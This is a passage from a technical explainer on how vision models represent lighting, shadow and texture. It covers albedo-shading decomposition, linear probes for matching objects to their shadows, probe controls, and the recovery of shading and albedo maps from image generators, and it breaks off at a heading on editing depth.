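# How vision models represent lighting, shadow and texture

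## What lighting, shadow and texture are, and what it means for a model to represent them

A vision model is a neural network that takes in images or produces them. Developers train these models to name the objects in a photograph, match pictures with captions or generate new pictures. The training data almost never include a description of the light. Interpretability researchers, who study what a trained network computes between its input and its output, have investigated whether these models encode lighting, shadow and texture anyway.

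The question is hard because an image does not record the light separately. A pixel measures how much light reached the camera from one point of the scene, which depends on how much light falls on the surface and how much of it the surface reflects. A white wall in a dim corner can produce the same pixel as a charcoal wall in full sun.

### One pixel, many explanations

The fraction of incoming light that a surface reflects, whatever the lighting, is its albedo. Ordinary black paint has an albedo of about 0.05 and ordinary white paint about 0.85. Shading is the part of an image's brightness that comes from the light falling on the surface, shadows included. For a matte surface the pixel is simply the product of the two, a formula that Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching*, credit to Barrow and Tenenbaum:

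I(x, y) = A(x, y) × S(x, y)

The image I at position (x, y) is the product of the albedo A and the shading S at that position. A surface with albedo 0.8 under shading 0.25 gives a pixel value of 0.20, and so does a surface with albedo 0.2 under shading 1.0. Any shading value S of 0.20 or more gives the same pixel value if the albedo is 0.20/S, so infinitely many combinations of albedo and shading could explain that pixel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum but doesn't make the two unknowns any easier to separate.

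Separating albedo from shading at any point requires information from the rest of the image and assumptions about what scenes are like. Retinex, a classical theory of how to separate them, assumes that albedo is constant within a patch of surface and jumps at its border, while shading changes gradually. It therefore attributes steep changes in brightness to albedo and gentle ones to shading. This works for a flat collage under a lamp, but it fails on hard-edged shadows and at the corner of a building, where the albedo stays the same but the light drops abruptly from one face to the next.

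Even obtaining the true answer for a test set takes physical work. To build the MIT Intrinsic Images dataset, researchers photographed 20 objects under 11 directional lights and spray-painted them grey to measure the shading on its own, according to Corbi and colleagues.

The product A × S does not hold for shiny surfaces, so the usual fix is to add a third term, giving I = A × S + R, where the residual R holds whatever a matte surface would not produce. A dark surface with albedo 0.1 in full light gives 0.10, and a faint reflection of the lamp can add another 0.10, which is another way to get 0.20. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) restricts the residual to values of zero or more, on the grounds that highlights and similar effects mostly add light.

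### Illumination, shadows, highlights and texture

Illumination is the light arriving in a scene, described by its direction, strength and colour, and by the size and number of its sources. Shading is the effect of that light on a particular surface. *ShadingNet* (2019) splits shading into direct light, ambient light (which also reaches places that direct light cannot) and cast shadows. Direct light on a matte surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the light's direction and the perpendicular to the surface. A surface that directly faces the light receives the full amount, and one turned about 75 degrees away receives about a quarter, so the shading of 0.25 in the example above does not require a shadow.

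An attached shadow lies on the object that causes it, like the dark side of a ball. A cast shadow falls where another object blocks the light. In *The art of the float*, Cooper, Casati and colleagues (2023) further divide cast shadows by where they fall. A contact shadow meets the object where the object touches the ground, while a detached shadow lies apart from the object and makes it appear to hover. A compact light source produces a sharp shadow that copies the object's shape, whereas diffuse light produces one that fades with distance and has no clear edge.

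An experiment in the same paper shows how much a cast shadow reveals about things outside its own borders. Seven people looked at rendered images of a wooden box and judged whether it lay flat, stood on one edge or did not touch the ground. Adding a shadow cut the odds of their answering that the box did not touch the ground by a factor of about 250. This change came almost entirely from the dark patch beside the box rather than from the box's own pixels.

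Highlights are the bright, mirror-like reflections of a light source on a glossy surface. They belong to the residual term, and they shift when the viewer moves, even if the light source and the object stay still.

Texture is a repeated local pattern, described by its statistics rather than by the position of any one element. Gravel is the standard example. *Aesthetics by Numbers* counts a field of stones as texture and the outline of one stone as an object. *Textures vs Non-Textures* proposes a more testable criterion, that a texture is an image region whose appearance global image statistics describe well. The test is whether a program can synthesise a similar-looking texture by matching those statistics alone. Such statistics pool measurements over a region, so they keep little or no information about location, as *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance*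 notes. Texture also overlaps with lighting. Much of gravel's look comes from small shadows between the stones, so it changes when the sun gets low.

For these reasons, methods that researchers developed on objects are hard to apply to light and texture. A dog has an outline, occupies one place and is either in the picture or not, whereas illumination has no outline and spreads over the whole scene. A cast shadow depends on at least a light source, an object that blocks the light and a surface that the shadow falls on, and the source is often outside the frame. Illumination and shadows also vary by degree, so a yes-or-no label loses information about them.

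### Activations and tokens

Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for an image, or for one part of it, is called an activation. Many current vision models are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and keep one activation, called a patch token, for each square. The base-size model in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. One more token, the class token, collects information from the whole image. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, and in each block an operation called self-attention updates every token using the others.

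Self-attention matters for shadows because it mixes information between tokens from different parts of an image. After a few blocks, the token for a dark patch of floor can carry information about a window on the far side of the room, which a model would need to treat the patch as a shadow. This mixing also means that a token may not describe the part of the image it came from.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme form of this. In a large model, about 2% of the patch tokens were outliers with roughly ten times the usual magnitude, mostly in uniform background areas. A linear model could recover the position of an ordinary token 41.7% of the time but that of an outlier only 22.8% of the time, and it also reconstructed the pixels of outlier patches less well. However, a classifier given a single outlier token identified aircraft types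 with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues' interpretation is that the network reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. The outliers disappeared when they added register tokens, which are extra tokens tied to no image location.

This matters for studying light because a soft gradient of light shows best on a blank wall. Patches of blank wall contain little information about objects, and in a model without registers they are the most likely to have lost their local content.

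### What the main families of model learn from

Supervised classifiers have the simplest objective. Developers supply images with category labels and adjust the network until it predicts the labels. The light in the picture matters only to the extent that it makes the labels easier or harder to predict.

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Captions provide a direct training signal about lighting only when they mention it, with words such as "sunset" or "candlelit".

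DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, uses self-distillation to learn without labels or captions. It trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student processes large and small crops of an image, while the teacher processes only the large ones. Their outputs must agree even though random colour changes, blurring and tone inversion have altered the crops. DINOv2 adds a second task. As *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes it, the training procedure masks some of the student's patches, and the student's features at those positions must match the teacher's features for the unmasked image. The newer *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) adds a technique to stop the patch-level features from degrading over long training.

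In a masked autoencoder (MAE), the encoder receives a random quarter of the image patches, and the decoder predicts the pixels in the rest. If half of a wall lies in shadow, the decoder must predict the shadowed brightness for any missing patch in that half. The training objective therefore rewards getting the product of albedo and shading right, but doesn't require the model to estimate the two factors separately.

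The two main kinds of image generator are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. In a GAN, one network turns random numbers into pictures, another learns to tell these from real photographs, and the two are trained against each other. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that its developers have added to an image. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Both kinds are trained to produce images that look like real photographs, in which shadows are consistent with one another.

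Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model and learn to produce text about images. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tests their reasoning about cast shadows and compares them with image generators. Neither kind of model is trained to estimate illumination, but according to the paper, only the generators have a usable prior about the light's direction. The paper attributes this difference to the training objective. That is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in data and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

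### Why training for recognition might remove the light

A representation f is invariant to a change T if applying T to an image doesn't change its representation: f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image x. Invariance to lighting is useful for recognition. A red mug has the same label in sun and in shade, so any difference between the activations for the two images is noise for the purpose of labeling.

DINO's training explicitly rewards ignoring brightness: if the teacher receives a bright version of a crop and the student a darkened one, the student lowers its error by producing an output that doesn't depend on brightness. By contrast, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports that random colour changes made MAE's results worse and that cropping was enough. *Relighting as a Probe of Visual Priors via Augmented Latent Intrinsics* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that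 MAE features gave better results than CLIP or DINO features when supplied to the same relighting system, which fits this difference in training.

DINO may still represent lighting after this training. Random colour changes alter a whole crop together and do not move a shadow or shift a lamp from left to right, so DINO's training requires something narrower than invariance to lighting. This requirement also applies at the output of the projection head, a small additional network that developers discard after training, so the layers beneath it can retain information that the head removes. And a network that has to tell a black coat from a white coat in shadow may need to estimate the light in its intermediate layers, if only to discount it.

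### Three things "represent" can mean

Claims that a model "represents" shadow run together three different findings.

In the weakest sense, a model represents a property if the property is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activations. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers that have the same sign when the light comes from the left and opposite signs when it comes from the right. A decoder can always find the light's direction by multiplying the numbers and checking the sign of the result. But a powerful enough decoder could also estimate the direction from the raw pixels, so its success may be due more to its own computation than to the model's.

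A stronger claim is that the model holds the property in a simple form. In the example just given, no weighted sum of the two numbers sorts every case. Had the first number alone measured how far to the left the light was, a weighted sum would have done. Researchers usually check for this with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen activations. (A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, looks for simplicity of another sort.)

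Training can change how a model represents a property, perhaps without removing the information. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DINO models of four sizes with and without the masked-patch task of DINOv2. They then fitted linear decoders to predict six properties of the underlying pixels from patch tokens, including average colour, edge orientation and local texture. In the two larger sizes, adding the task lowered all six scores at the last block. Colour and texture were therefore harder to decode linearly, though a non-linear decoder might still recover them. None of the six properties measures light separately, since even average colour mixes albedo with shading.

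The strongest claim is that the property affects what the model outputs. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they deliberately change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is easy in the relighting system of Xing and colleagues, which has a separate code for the light. Blending the codes of two lighting conditions while keeping the rest fixed makes highlights in the output picture appear and shift accordingly. A classifier has no such separate code, so a researcher must first find a candidate direction in its activations, and may then discover that changing it doesn't alter any predictions.

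Weng and colleagues' results show that a model's performance can change without a matching change in the information that can be read from it. In their two smaller models, the masked-patch task left colour and texture about as decodable as before, but the models became worse at following objects through video by matching patches. In the two larger models, colour and texture became less decodable in the deep layers, and tracking improved slightly.

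## Linear probes for shadows

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled images through the frozen model and records the activation v at one layer. The probe then computes a score

s(v) = w · v + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of v, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "yes". Training adjusts only w and b, so the model itself learns nothing from the labels. For a continuous target, such as the angle of the light, the score itself is the prediction.

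Cast shadows don't quite fit this method, because a shadow and the object that casts it are in different parts of the picture, and a single activation describes only one place. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng et al., NeurIPS 2024) probes pairs of regions instead.

### Matching an object to its shadow

The photographs come from SOBA, a dataset with outlines of objects and shadows and a record of which shadow belongs to which object. Each pair consists of an object, A, and a shadow, B, from the same photograph. A pair is positive if B is A's shadow and negative if B belongs to a different object. Because B is always a shadow, the probe only has to predict whether it belongs to A, not whether it is a shadow. Zhan and colleagues used 400 images for training (7,152 pairs), 100 for validation (1,952 pairs) and 160 for testing (2,352 pairs),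 with half of the pairs positive.

Zhan and colleagues run each image through the frozen model and take the features at one layer, which form a coarse grid with one vector per cell. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image, then average the vectors inside the object's outline to get vA and those inside the shadow's outline to get vB. The input to the probe is |vA − vB|, the absolute difference of each entry. If vA is (0.9, 0.2) and vB is (0.4, 0.6), the input is (0.5, 0.4). Removing the signs makes the answer the same whichever region comes first. They keep the signs for questions where order matters, such as which of two regions is farther away.

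The probe is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. A setting called C controls how heavily it penalises training pairs on the wrong side of the boundary. For each model, Zhan and colleagues train probes at different layers with values of C from 0.001 to 1,000, then evaluate the combination of layer and C with the best validation AUC on the test set.

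Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, adds another setting to the search. It works on noisy inputs, so they mix the image's compressed code z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The time step t runs up to 1,000, and a larger t means more noise. The search covered every 20th step at eight layers, with an empty text prompt and features averaged over eight draws of noise. The best step for shadows was 160, when much of the image is still intact.

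The other models are DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and VQGAN (an older generator that builds an image piece by piece). The table gives Zhan and colleagues' test results, with their material task for comparison.

| Model | Best layer for shadow | Shadow, test AUC (%) | Material, test AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 29 of 40 | 95.8 | 83.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | second of 4 decoder layers | 95.4 | 83.6 |
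| OpenCLIP | 28 of 48 | 94.9 | 78.7 |
| DINO | 2 of 12 | 92.2 | 78.8 |
| VQGAN | 8 of 48 | 89.0 | 65.5 |

### How to read an AUC of 95.8

If you pick one matching pair and one mismatched pair at random, the DINOv2 probe scores the matching pair higher 95.8% of the time. AUC depends only on this ranking. It doesn't determine where to put the cut-off between "yes" and "no", and accuracy at any particular cut-off can be much lower.

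Zhan and colleagues report no error bars because they say computing them would take too much computation. A standard formula gives a sampling error of about half a point for these scores if all 2,352 test pairs are independent. Pairs from the same photograph share objects and lighting, so the true error is probably larger. The number of pairs is exactly twice the number of regions in all three splits, which suggests that each pair was counted in both orders. The second copy would add no information, because |vA − vB| is the same in either order. The 0.4-point gap between DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion is therefore too small to rank them, though VQGAN is clearly behind.

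The material task is harder than the shadow task, so the last two columns don't establish that these models encode shadows better than materials. Two regions made of the same material count as a match even if they look different and are at opposite ends of a room, whereas a shadow is usually right next to its object.

### Distance as a shortcut

Suppose a rule ignored light and accepted a pair whenever the two regions touched. If 90% of matching pairs and 10% of mismatched pairs touched, the rule would have an AUC of 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show that contact alone could give a high AUC. The rule would fail on detached shadows, like that of a person in mid-jump, and in crowds, where one person's shadow falls across another's feet.

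The probe very probably has access to the distance between the two regions. Vision transformers add a position code to every patch token at the input, and much of it survives. Darcet and colleagues could often recover a token's location with a linear model. If some entries of v follow horizontal and vertical position, then the same entries of |vA − vB| measure how far apart the regions are, and the SVM can use this distance by giving those entries negative weights.

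Two baselines would show how much this matters: a probe that receives only the positions of the regions, and the same probe on an untrained network, whose features contain colour and position but nothing learned. Zhan and colleagues report neither in the main text or appendix. The "Random" column in their results is a nominal 50, not a measurement. Their result shows that the features contain information that identifies the right shadow, but not how much of that information concerns light.

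Explanations based on colour and position are more plausible for DINO because its best layer for shadows is the second of twelve, whereas its best layers for material, depth, physical support and the two questions about planes are between the seventh and the ninth. Two blocks leave little opportunity to combine evidence about where the light comes from, yet the probe still reaches 92.2%.

### DepthCues

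In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on six cues that people use to judge depth. Their light-shadow task also uses SOBA, so it tests the same question as Zhan and colleagues on much the same photographs, with 4,716 training pairs and 860 test pairs. The probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer, and its input is the signed difference vA − vB. The score is accuracy averaged over five training runs.

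Danier and colleagues also tried a linear probe on two of the models, DINOv2 and the depth estimator DepthAnythingV2, and found it close to random on light-shadow. That looks like a contradiction of Zhan and colleagues' result for DINOv2, but the signs explain it. With a signed input,

w · (vA − vB) = w · vA − w · vB

so the score is a number for the object minus a number for the shadow. Take two objects, A₁ and A₂, with shadows B₁ and B₂. The scores of the two correct pairs add up to w · (vA₁ + vA₂ − vB₁ − vB₂), and so do the scores of the two wrong pairs. No choice of w can put both correct pairs above both wrong ones, whatever the model encodes. An absolute value avoids the problem because it depends on the two regions jointly, and a hidden layer can construct one. On the size and texture-gradient tasks, where the question is which region is larger or closer, a difference between two separate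 numbers is exactly what the probe needs. There the linear probe did nearly as well as the non-linear one.

The same algebra applies to Zhan and colleagues' result. Their classifier is linear, but it works on the output of a non-linear step that the researchers supplied.

The texture-gradient task tests whether a model's features capture how a pattern looks denser and more compressed as a surface recedes. Danier and colleagues rendered flat, textured planes viewed from an angle and marked two regions of equal size. The probe must predict which region is closer. They flipped the images at random so that the probe could not rely on higher regions being farther away.

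| Model | Training | Light-shadow (%) | Texture gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthAnythingV2 | depth maps, starting from DINOv2 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| DeiT III | category labels | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | image generation | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| CroCo | completing one view of a scene from another | 78.3 | 92.4 |
| MAE | predicting hidden patches | 75.7 | 70.0 |
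| DINO | self-supervised | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| CLIP | captions | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 61.3 | 68.3 |

For comparison, the researchers averaged about 95% when they did a sample from all six tasks themselves. With 860 test pairs, the sampling error on the light-shadow task is just over one percentage point, so the top two models are effectively tied. MAE and DINO are also effectively tied on this task, although MAE's features worked better in the relighting system of Xing and colleagues.

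CroCo scores highest on texture gradient, and the other two models trained on several views of a scene are in the top four. Danier and colleagues suggest that seeing one surface from different viewpoints teaches a model about fine surface detail. The models also differ in data and architecture, so this explanation remains a guess.

On light-shadow, the five convolutional classifiers all score between 61% and 62.5%, while every transformer except CLIP scores at least 74%. This gap could be due to self-attention or to position codes, which convolutional networks lack. CLIP's low score is odd because OpenCLIP came close to the top in Zhan and colleagues' test, though their version was much larger, which may partly explain the difference. But the CLIP features in DepthCues also gave only 0.59% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition with 1,000 categories. Danier and colleagues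 attribute this to leaving out the class token. I would be wary of concluding that CLIP lacks information about shadows from features that fail so badly at recognition.

DepthCues includes a position baseline, which replaces the model's features with pixel coordinates. The probe receives only the offset between the centres of the two regions, and its score serves as a floor for the task. This is a slightly weak control for shadows, because an object and its shadow can touch even when their centres are far apart, as with a tall tree.

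Danier and colleagues also show two light-shadow examples that all five of the best models got wrong. In both, the object overlaps the shadow in question, and in one, that shadow belongs to something else. A rule based on contact would also get that example wrong, but two hand-picked examples are weak evidence that the models use such a rule.

The search over layers gives better evidence that distance alone doesn't explain the probes' accuracy. For DINOv2, validation accuracy on light-shadow is 67.1% at layer 3, 79.2% at layer 6 and 89.2% at layer 9. Position codes enter at the input, so if location explained everything, layer 3 should do about as well as layer 9. The middle layers seem to add something, though it could be a general grouping of things that belong together, which has little to do with light. DINO's accuracy hardly rises, from 81.2% at layer 3 to a maximum of 83.2%.

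In DeiT III, which learns from category labels, probe accuracy falls from 87.0% at layer 6 to 66.4% at layer 12. In DINOv2, it is still 87.9% at the last layer. Anyone who probed only the last layer of DeiT III would wrongly conclude that the network had barely any usable information about which shadow goes with which object.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy can also reflect its own ability to learn arbitrary rules, not just the information in the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring that ability with a control task, in which the labels are random but consistent.

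The method comes from research on language. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a version for parts of speech. The researcher assigns a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary and then relabels the whole dataset accordingly, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on this only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

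selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason for some caution about the hidden layer in the DepthCues probe.

For shadows, high selectivity is not enough to show that the representation encodes the property, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way. If a researcher gave every object-shadow pair a random label, the control probe would score about 50% on new pairs, and selectivity would be about 45 points even if the real probe used only distance.

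A better control trains a second probe on labels shuffled in a way that preserves the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for language models, where a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts its label. The researchers shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC, which is measured from 0 to 1, was 0.284 higher than the controls' in one model and 0.263 higher in another.

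The same design would work for shadows. One could group the pairs by the distance between object and shadow, shuffle the labels within each group, and train the probe again. The control probe could then use only distance. In the invented example above, it would score 90%, so DINOv2's selectivity would be 5.8 points.

Selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, so it looked unselective even though other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can be independent of the representation. A representation that identifies each word makes any labelling of words easier to learn, including a random one. An untrained network is therefore a useful second baseline, since it shows what the architecture and input provide before training.

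Better training pairs can remove a shortcut before the probe is trained. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) studies an unrelated problem, vision-language models that answer questions about images they haven't received. It pairs slightly reworded questions about the same image, because otherwise topic words or response length can reveal the label. For shadows, one could match each true pair with a false pair that has the same gap, or render a scene twice with the lamp moved.

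### Keeping each scene on one side of the split

None of these controls helps if the test images resemble the training images too closely. A photograph of three people produces several pairs that reuse the same objects and shadows, and two photographs of one street corner share their walls, paving and light. If some of these pairs are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the scene. All images of a scene therefore have to go in the same set.

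Zhan and colleagues took their training and validation images from different scenes in two indoor datasets, NYUv2 and ScanNetv2. They split SOBA by image but don't describe separating it by scene. Their Stable Diffusion probe scored 96.2% on the training pairs and 95.4% on both the validation and the test pairs. Such a small gap would normally be evidence against memorisation, but the gap would also be small if the splits shared scenes.

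### Where in a transformer to probe

Both shadow studies, from 2024, compare layers but not the steps inside a layer. A transformer layer normalises its input, applies self-attention and adds the result back to the input. It then normalises again, expands each token with a linear step, applies a non-linear function, compresses the token with a second linear step and adds that result back too. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) records the output of each of these eight operations in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, and notes that researchers normally probe only the last operation's output.

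*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 vision models, including the newer DINOv3 and AIMv2, and 18 image-classification datasets. Probing worked best on the output of the non-linear function in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and on the output of a block, the usual choice, in only 5.9%. Each token is typically four times as long at the output of the non-linear function, so the probe has more weights. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the output of the expanding step is equally long and was best far less often.

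Probing block outputs at the best layer recovered 31.9% of the possible improvement on average, while probing the non-linear function's output at its best layer recovered 78.1%. The improvement tended to be larger on datasets where the models did worse.

None of the 18 datasets tests shadow recognition, but one, the Describable Textures Dataset, tests texture recognition. On it, the standard probe scored 81.6% with DINOv2, 82.7% with DINOv3 and 83.9% with AIMv2, using the 307-million-parameter version of each model. Probing the non-linear function's output in the last layer instead lowered all three scores by 0.7 to 1.8 points, although it helped on most other datasets. Probing a different layer or step raised the three texture scores by 0.6 to 1.5 points.

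Odonnat and colleagues picked the best locations by test accuracy, so these gains are upper limits. A shadow study that searched inside the blocks would have to choose the location on validation images, as Zhan and colleagues chose layers. It might well get higher scores than theirs, but it would need the same controls for distance.

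## Recovering shading and surface colour from image generators

The probes described so far return one answer for each pair of regions, but a map of shading or albedo needs a value at every pixel. Image generators already contain layers that turn internal vectors into a full-size picture. If a small change makes those layers output a scene's shading instead of its photograph, researchers don't need a separate decoder, which could compute much of the shading itself rather than read it from the generator's vectors.

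### A fixed offset in StyleGAN

StyleGAN is a GAN that generates pictures of one kind of subject, such as bedrooms. It converts random numbers into a latent code w, and a synthesis network turns that code into an image. Each layer of this network receives its own copy of the code, which sets the strength of that layer's channels. Researchers can edit each copy separately, and call the full set w⁺.

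Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, searched for an offset d that turns the picture into a map of the same scene:

G(w⁺ + d) ≈ shading of G(w⁺)

Here G is the unaltered StyleGAN, and d is the same for every bedroom. A second offset produces albedo, and others produce depth and surface normals (the direction each bit of surface faces). To find an offset, the researchers generated about 2,000 scenes, used an existing program to produce a target map for each, and adjusted d to minimise the average absolute difference between StyleGAN's output and the target. About 200 scenes were often enough, and a search took less than two minutes on one GPU.

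The targets for albedo and shading came from a decomposition model by Forsyth and Rock. *StyLitGAN* (Bhattad and Forsyth, 2022) reports that this model learned from artificial samples whose statistics follow Retinex, rather than from measured albedo. Its maps are therefore likely to share Retinex's errors at the edges of hard shadows.

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem searched for the albedo and shading offsets independently, but multiplying the two maps together nearly reproduced the original picture. The leftover error |I − A × S| was smaller than for the decomposition model's own maps. They show this with example images and don't report an average. A small error also doesn't prove that the separation is right. If the albedo map were a copy of the picture and the shading map were 1 everywhere, the error would be zero even though shading and albedo hadn't been separated.

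Stability under changing light is a better test, since albedo and shape should stay the same when a lamp is turned on. Bhattad and colleagues rendered each of 214 generated scenes under 16 lighting conditions. The surface normals from conventional prediction networks shifted by about 8 degrees on average, and StyleGAN's shifted much less. They report a similar trend for albedo but give figures only for normals.

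They also checked whether an offset could make StyleGAN perform arbitrary image operations, and found no offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture. This rules out the possibility that offsets can produce any operation, but it is a weak test of their argument. An offset changes the strength of whole channels and has no obvious way to move content across the image, so a swap should be difficult whatever the network encodes. A stricter control would be to look for an offset that produces a map with everything in place but no physical meaning.

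The method also works only on pictures generated by StyleGAN. Applying it to a photograph requires a code that reproduces the photograph, and the existing ways of finding one did not preserve the structure that the offsets rely on.

### Low-rank updates

Diffusion models have no known latent code that one can shift in this way. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, therefore changed the weights, but only slightly, using a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W instead uses

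W′ = W + BA

where W stays frozen and training adjusts only B and A. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With a rank of 2, B is 1,000 by 2 and A is 2 by 1,000, so the update has just 4,000 adjustable numbers. (This A is a matrix and has nothing to do with albedo.) One of the two matrices starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

The layers that receive the update depend on the generator:

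- In Stable Diffusion, they are the self-attention layers and the cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the text prompt.
- In StyleGAN, they are the layers that convert the latent code into channel strengths.
- In VQGAN, they are the attention layers of the decoder.

Du and colleagues train a separate update for each type of map and do not change the generator's output layers. In the simplest version for Stable Diffusion, the network takes the compressed code of an ordinary image and the prompt "shading" or "albedo", and outputs the map's code in a single step. The usual decoder then expands that code to full size. Training minimises the mean squared difference from a reference map, which for albedo and shading again comes from Forsyth and Rock's model.

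The default rank of 8 increased the number of weights by 0.17% to 0.57%. At rank 2, the update to Stable Diffusion had about 400,000 weights, or 0.04% of the model, and still gave good surface normals. Accuracy was highest with 4,000 labelled images, but 250 were enough for credible maps. Each image provides many training values, because a map of 512 by 512 pixels has about 262,000 labelled values, though neighbouring values are far from independent.

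The table shows how far the recovered maps were from the references, on 500 generated images for each GAN and VQGAN, and 1,000 for Stable Diffusion. RMS error is the square root of the average squared difference.

| Generator | Training images | Normals, mean error (degrees) | Albedo, RMS error | Shading, RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | faces | 19.97 | 0.0345 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN2 | faces | 16.93 | 0.0283 | 0.0110 |
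| StyleGAN-XL | faces | 15.28 | 0.0287 | 0.0125 |
| StyleGAN2 | bedrooms | 13.94 | 0.0270 | 0.0074 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.09 | 0.1065 | 0.0119 |
| Stable Diffusion, one step | mixed | 16.63 | 0.0487 | 0.0118 |
| Stable Diffusion, many steps | mixed | 21.41 | 0.0881 | 0.0099 |

The shading errors look tiny, but they are weak evidence because they don't separate success from failure. Du and colleagues inspected the maps from StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet and concluded that it had failed to recover either albedo or shading. Yet its shading error of 0.0119 is practically the same as that of one-step Stable Diffusion, which they count as a success, and lower than that of StyleGAN-XL trained on faces. Perhaps the reference shading maps vary so little that an almost uniform grey map would also score well. The error of a uniform map would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it. The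 albedo error does distinguish the failed model.

All these figures also measure agreement with another model's output rather than with the physical scene, so a recovered map that copied that model's mistakes at shadow edges would score higher than one that corrected them.

### Whether the update finds shading or learns it

Du and colleagues argue that the generator already encodes the maps, and that the update is too small to learn them from scratch. Their main evidence is a control experiment in which they trained the same kind of update on a Stable Diffusion network with random weights, and it failed to produce usable normals. The update therefore depends on something the network learned in training.

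Recovery could still depend on fairly general features. A trained network has features for edges, regions and objects, which would help with almost any visual task. An untrained network lacks these features, so its failure doesn't show whether the trained network already computes shading or only has features useful for computing it.

Another experiment in the paper supports the more modest interpretation. Du and colleagues applied the update, along with a linear output layer, to DINOv2, which does not generate images. On real photographs, the mean error in surface normals was 19.74 degrees for DINOv2 and 20.31 for one-step Stable Diffusion. A model evidently does not need to learn to generate images for this kind of recovery to work, although the DINOv2 maps had visible discontinuities.

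Du and colleagues also compared the update with a linear probe. With 4,000 labelled images, the probe's mean error was 28.52 degrees and the update's was 20.31. With 16,000 images, the probe's error fell only to 28.22 degrees. So the probe could not recover most of what the update did. The researchers conclude that the information is spread across the network and that probing one layer at a time misses it. The result is equally compatible with the update performing new computation, because it changes many layers, each of which affects the next.

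The rank-2 test, the 250-image test, the random-weights control and the comparison with linear probes all used surface normals, and none has a counterpart for albedo or shading. There are reasons to expect shading to be easier to recover. Du and colleagues note that updates for albedo and shading usually needed about half as many training steps as those for normals and depth. *Monocular Normal Estimation via Shading Sequence Estimation* (2026) compared the compressed codes that Stable Diffusion's encoder produces for 1,000 images, 1,000 normal maps and 1,000 shading maps. The shading codes tended to lie closer to the image codes than the normal-map codes did. The comparison used averaged codes and a plotting method that can distort distances, but the finding is intuitive because a shading map, unlike a normal map, looks like a grey photograph. A generator may therefore need only a small change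 to output something that resembles shading.

If the maps are a by-product of learning to generate images, better generators should give better maps. Du and colleagues found this pattern for shape but not for shading. They measured generator quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On faces, FID was 9.6 for VQGAN, 3.62 for StyleGAN2 and 2.19 for StyleGAN-XL. Normals and depth improved at each step, while shading got slightly worse. Albedo improved from VQGAN to StyleGAN2 and then stayed level. Successive versions of Stable Diffusion also gave better normals as their images improved.

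These results show that a trained generator's features contain enough information for a small update to imitate a standard decomposition into albedo and shading, but not that the generator computes either map when it makes an ordinary picture. Du and colleagues list how the models use this information as an open question, and answering it requires an intervention.

### Editing depth inside a diffusion model

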